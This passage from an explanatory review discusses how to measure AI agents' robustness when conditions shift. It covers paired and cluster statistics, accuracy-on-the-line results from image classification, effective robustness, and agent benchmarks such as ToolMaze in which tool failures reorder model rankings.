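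Suppose a tester has dealt with all these problems and runs 100 tasks, each once with a perturbation and once without. The results below are invented.

| | Perturbed run succeeds | Perturbed run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run succeeds | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Clean run fails | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The success rate falls from 80% to 68%. Only the 24 tasks with different outcomes contribute to the drop. With $b = 18$ tasks that succeeded only in the clean run, $c = 6$ that succeeded only in the perturbed run, and $n = 100$, the drop and its standard error are

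$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.12, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{22.56}}{100} \approx 0.0475$$

The approximate 95% interval is $d \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$, or 2.7 to 21.3 points, so the perturbation probably did some harm. If the tester had treated the runs as two separate samples instead of pairs, the standard error would have been 0.061 and the interval would have just included zero. Pairing helps because an easy task tends to succeed in both conditions and a hard one to fail in both, so the differences in difficulty largely cancel. Matching robot runs by task and seed, as LIBERO-MOR does, has the same advantage.

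The calculation assumes that the 100 tasks are independent. Suppose instead that they are 20 scenarios with five variants each, such as the same refund request with different names and amounts. A fault that makes the agent fail one variant will probably make it fail the others, so the fifth variant adds much less information than a new scenario would.

A standard correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variants per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results (here, the within-pair differences). With $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the factor is 3. The 100 pairs then provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to between −4 and 28 points. Because this interval includes zero, the results no longer establish that the perturbation did any harm.

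A tester who doesn't know $\rho$ can use a cluster bootstrap instead. This method draws whole scenarios at random, with replacement, keeps all their variants together and recalculates the drop. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. He and colleagues used this method where several runs came from related items. For one fault, which changed the option of an ordered product, they had 30 cases from only 15 orders. Timely contrary evidence appeared in 10 of Claude Sonnet 5's 19 runs with this fault, and the bootstrap interval was 20% to 75%. Treating the 19 runs as independent would have given roughly 32% to 73%.

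RetryRealistic has the same structure on a larger scale, with 2,100 runs on only 30 tasks. The repetitions show fairly precisely how these agents handle those tasks, but a claim about tool failures in general is still based on a sample of 30.

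## Whether an ordinary benchmark score predicts behaviour under shift

A sound obstacle test takes a lot of work. If the agents with the best ordinary benchmark scores also do best when conditions change, most of that work is wasted, because a buyer could choose by those scores alone. *PACE* (2026) would save even more work. It argues that cheap tests without agents can predict scores on agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because both require abilities such as planning and writing code.

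The best evidence for relying on ordinary scores comes from image classification, where researchers could train thousands of models and test each one twice.

### A straight line in image classification

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image classifiers, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They tested each one on new images from the training distribution and on images from a different distribution. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and plotted one against the other. The probit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% covers about eleven times as much of the axis as a rise from 50% to 51%.

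On many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Ordinary test | Shifted test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | A new collection made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | A new collection made in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
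| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Training a model for longer, on more images, or with different settings changed its position on the line, but it stayed on the line. For the shifts in the first few rows, a classifier could therefore have been chosen from this group by its ordinary score.

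The relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift has important exceptions. In one dataset, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. The relation was also weak when Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images, and when they divided the wildlife photographs differently.

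Accuracy on an ordinary benchmark can even be negatively correlated with accuracy under shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen when the training data contains wrong labels and irrelevant features that a model can use to fit them. Shortcuts can have the same effect.

A more basic reason not to assume that agents follow such a line is that most of the classifiers on each line had trained on the same images. In the wildlife data, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that hadn't. Commercial agents run on models that different companies trained on different data, so they may well not share a line.

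Even if a line fits the ordinary and shifted scores perfectly, someone must first run the shifted test on a number of models to find that line and measure how much accuracy drops under the shift. At best, the ordinary score makes it unnecessary to repeat the shifted test on every new model.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already used such a line to separate robustness from general accuracy. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be model $f$'s ordinary accuracy and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its shifted accuracy. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is $x$. The model's effective robustness is

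$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. Model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and model B scores 90% and 76%. Calculating effective robustness also requires a baseline, so suppose the shift typically halves the odds of a correct answer. This baseline is a straight line on a log-odds scale, which is how the researchers fitted theirs. A's odds of 4 to 1 should then fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7%, and B's odds of 9 to 1 should fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%.

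$$\rho(A) = 75 - 66.7 = 8.3 \text{ points}, \qquad \rho(B) = 76 - 81.8 = -5.8 \text{ points}$$

B is still slightly more accurate under the shift, but A's accuracy is much higher than its ordinary score would predict. A developer who wants to know which training method produces robustness should therefore study A.

Positive effective robustness isn't always an improvement, so Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a developer applies a technique to a model. Models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames, but this training lowered a standard network's accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average. It lowered ordinary accuracy so much that the models' shifted accuracy was above the accuracy predicted by the line, even though they did worse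 on both tests.

Taori and colleagues also evaluated 204 models in 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. Injected tool failures are artificial too, so an agent's response to them may not predict how it handles real failures. A separate test is worth running only if it predicts behaviour under real failures better than the ordinary score does, and the tool-failure tests described here haven't been shown to do so.

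### Evidence from agents

Nobody has published a study of agents on the scale of Miller and colleagues' work, which tested thousands of models. The most favourable result for the ordinary score comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark and then built a new set of 19 tasks, mostly from other fields, such as physics and engineering. They ran 12 agents on both sets. All 12 used OpenAI's Codex harness, but with different models and settings.

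The agents averaged 94.0% on the 39 original tasks and 90.8% on the new ones. The original scores were a good guide to whether these agents would do well in physics, but they didn't predict which agent would do best. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.06. A low correlation is expected when scores are this close to the maximum. The 12 agents solved between 16 and 19 of the new tasks, and each task is worth 5.3 points.

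The new scores may also be slightly too high. After the 12 runs, Nadgir and colleagues examined the tasks that agents had failed, found errors, and removed five tasks. Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but reviewing only the failures can't find tasks that agents passed undeservedly. Changing the scientific field also doesn't change the structure of the task or the tools, so the result provides little evidence about how agents handle broken tools.

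Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that rankings of agents don't transfer. They cite a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. For the teams with both a public score and a score on hidden tasks, they compared the two rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed. The correlation was 0.69 for the 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 for the 13 teams in the execution track.

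The second figure has a 95% interval of −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues call it only suggestive. The planning result, by contrast, was a correlation of 0.69, so the public ranking was a fairly good guide to the ranking on hidden tasks. Scores still fell by an average of 11.3 points on those tasks, so the public score predicted a team's rank better than its success rate. Patel and colleagues also cite rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between pairs of agent benchmarks. They say in advance that their concern would be moot if, for example, rank correlations under most kinds of shift reached 0.85.

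In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models on the general-assistant benchmark GAIA and on τ-bench, and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. The ratio of the score with faults to the ordinary score, capped at 1, was close to 1 for most models, so the ordinary score was a good estimate of the score with faults like these. The models differed much more when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their perturbations cover only some of the changes agents meet.

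The evidence from robots is less reassuring. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested four models on real robots doing four jobs, such as folding shorts. In the familiar setting, π0 succeeded about 72% of the time, ACT 48%, and OpenVLA and RDT-1B about 13%. With unfamiliar objects, π0's success rate fell by only about 13%, but ACT's fell to 5%, no better than the two weakest models. The familiar-setting scores correctly predicted which model would do best with unfamiliar objects, but not that ACT would lose its lead over the weakest two.

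### ToolMaze: from first place to fifth

ToolMaze, which puts a fault at a chosen step of each task, is the clearest example of a benchmark where the ranking of language-model agents changes under shift. The table shows success rates on its 400 tasks without faults and with explicit transient faults, where a tool returns an error once and then works. The prompt did not warn the agents about faults. The last two columns apply the idea of effective robustness, using a straight line fitted to these nine models.

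| Model | No fault | Explicit transient fault | Predicted by the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 49.00% | 61.3% | −12.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 60.00% | 60.6% | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75% | 58.0% | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.00% | 67.25% | 57.2% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.75% | 68.00% | 57.1% | +10.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50% | 36.50% | 49.3% | −12.8 |
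| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.25% | 42.50% | 41.0% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.00% | 42.25% | 40.8% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.50% | 40.50% | 40.5% | 0.0 |

Sonnet ranked first without faults and fifth with them, while DeepSeek rose from fifth to first. With 400 tasks per model, their 19-point gap under faults is far too large to be chance, whereas the changes in ranking in WildGrid could be.

Across all nine models, the correlation between the two columns is +0.73. Among the top five alone it is −0.87, but this is weak evidence that agents with better ordinary scores recover worse, because five points can form almost any pattern and these models' ordinary scores differ too little to predict much. The five strongest models beat the three Qwen models both with and without faults. But ordinary scores did not predict the ranking under faults within the top five, nor did they predict MiniMax's result.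 MiniMax beat the Qwen models by about 14 points without faults and lost to all of them with faults.

These results are closer to those of Rabanser and colleagues than they first appear. Five of the nine models kept at least 96% of their ordinary success rate, so this fault had little effect on most of them. But a buyer couldn't have known from the ordinary scores alone that Sonnet was one of the exceptions.

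Sonnet's success rate fell most on the single-chain (C1) tasks, where the agent has to call the failed tool again. It dropped from 87% to 36%, while DeepSeek's fell from 82% to 74%. A model that can finish 87% of these tasks should be able to call a tool twice. When the prompt warned that tools might fail, Sonnet's overall success rate under this fault rose to 75.50%, the highest of any model and almost as high as without faults.

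Sonnet evidently could recover but often didn't unless it was warned to expect trouble. The warning didn't directly tell agents to retry, though its sample failure report mentioned a tool that still returned bad data "after retry", which may have been a useful hint. The unwarned score measures an agent's default behaviour, while the warned score is closer to a measure of its ability. A company that writes its own prompts can add a warning in a few sentences, so it should compare agents by their warned scores. Someone who uses an agent with a fixed prompt should look at the unwarned score.

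The warning only partly restored the original ranking, as DeepSeek (71.25%) still beat GLM-5.1 (66.25%) and Gemini (65.25%). Whether a model expects failures also explains much less of the result when a tool returns wrong data without an error. Even with the warning, GLM-5.1 succeeded on only 14.75% of tasks in which the first tool response was wrong. This was about a third of Gemini's rate, although GLM-5.1 had the higher ordinary score.

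### Does recovery improve more slowly as models grow?

Zhu and colleagues claim that, on ToolMaze, success on tasks without faults grows 3.66 times faster with model size than recovery does. They fitted a line to each measure across six open-weight models, with the number of parameters on a logarithmic scale. For each tenfold increase in size, success without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points. They infer that recovery won't come as a by-product of larger models and that developers may need to train for it.

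Six models are a very small sample for this comparison. The ratio is also fragile because its denominator, the recovery slope, is the smaller and less certain of the two slopes. If the true recovery slope were half as steep, the ratio would be 7.3, and if it were twice as steep, the ratio would be 1.8. The paper gives no uncertainty interval for either slope.

The six models come from four families, which differ in training data and methods as well as size. Two of them, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-397B, allow a rough check within one family. The larger has more than eleven times as many parameters, so the fitted line predicts a score about 19 points higher without faults. Its actual score was half a point higher (42.00% against 41.50%). In a second set of fault-free results, which the paper lists beside the warned runs, the gap was 6.5 points. Much of the 17.85 points must therefore come from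 differences between families, particularly the high scores of GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek.

Recovery rates also barely differed within the family. Averaged over the four faults without a warning, the smaller model recovered in 29.5% of exposed runs and the larger in 29.6%. But the larger model recovered more often when tools returned errors and less often when they returned wrong data.

It isn't clear that total parameters are the right measure of size. The two Qwen3.5 models use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 billion and 17 billion respectively. Qwen3.6-27B has the fewest total parameters of the three but uses the most, because it uses all 27 billion.

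Floor effects probably flatten the recovery line as well. When wrong data came without a warning, all six models recovered in under 13% of exposed runs, and these faults make up half of the average. Near zero, a small rise in percentage points can be a large improvement. Going from 5% to 10% multiplies the odds of success by 2.1, about as much as going from 42% to 60%, but adds only 5 points instead of 18. Zhu and colleagues mention a floor effect when they compare explicit and implicit faults, but don't apply the same caution to model size.

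The paper's practical conclusion may still be right, since a larger model clearly doesn't guarantee better recovery. But the 3.66 figure shouldn't be used as a scaling law. Rabanser and colleagues tested other models with milder faults and found that robustness generally improved with size. The paper's claim that prompting doesn't address the problem either is too strong, because the warning raised Gemini's average success under faults from 26.38% to 46.25%.

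### When the ordinary score is enough

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026; a different team from ToolMaze's) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that comparing models and checking whether one system stays stable under stated changes are different uses of a benchmark. An ordinary score can be enough for the first use and still provide no information about the second.

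For a choice between two agents, the main question is how often the obstacle will occur. Let $s_0$ be an agent's success rate without the fault, $s_1$ its rate with the fault, and $f$ the share of tasks in which the fault occurs. Its overall success rate is

$$(1-f)\,s_0 + f\,s_1$$

If tools fail in a fraction $f$ of tasks, the unwarned ToolMaze figures give Sonnet an overall success rate of $77 - 28f$ percent and DeepSeek $69.75 - 1.75f$ percent. The rates are equal at $f = 7.25/26.25$, or about 28%. If tools fail in 5% of a company's tasks, Sonnet is still the better choice by about 6 points, despite its much larger drop when tools fail. A separate test with tool failures would change the decision only where tools fail very often, or where failing after a fault does more damage than an ordinary failure, for example because the agent pays a bill twice.

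An ordinary benchmark score is also enough to rule out a much weaker agent if someone has already measured how ordinary scores relate to performance under a similar shift, using similar agents. Those measurements go out of date quickly when models improve as fast as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

A tester can sometimes learn more from an ordinary benchmark by labelling the conditions in each task. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) did this for 68 agents on 99 tasks in which the agent had to reach a reward in a simulated arena. Two agents had similar success rates, but one reliably reached large, nearby rewards and the other failed unpredictably everywhere. A buyer whose rewards are all large and close should prefer the first, and can find that out without a new test. The method works only for conditions that the benchmark already contains, so if no tool ever fails in the benchmark,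 labelling can't show how an agent responds to a tool failure.

A separate test under shift is most useful when the agents being compared have similar ordinary scores, or when the obstacle changes what the agent should do, as a locked file or a missing signature does. The test is also necessary when someone needs to know the success rate under shift, as an insurer or a hospital might, because even if ordinary scores predict the ranking perfectly, they don't show how far success rates will drop.

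The cost depends on how small a difference matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, a tester needs roughly this many independent tasks for each agent:

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting the gap between DeepSeek's 68% and Sonnet's 49% takes about 100 tasks per agent. Detecting a 5-point gap around 60% takes about 1,500. A modest test can therefore identify an agent whose success rate drops sharply when a tool fails. Ranking several agents that all cope fairly well takes far more tasks and is less likely to change which one someone chooses.
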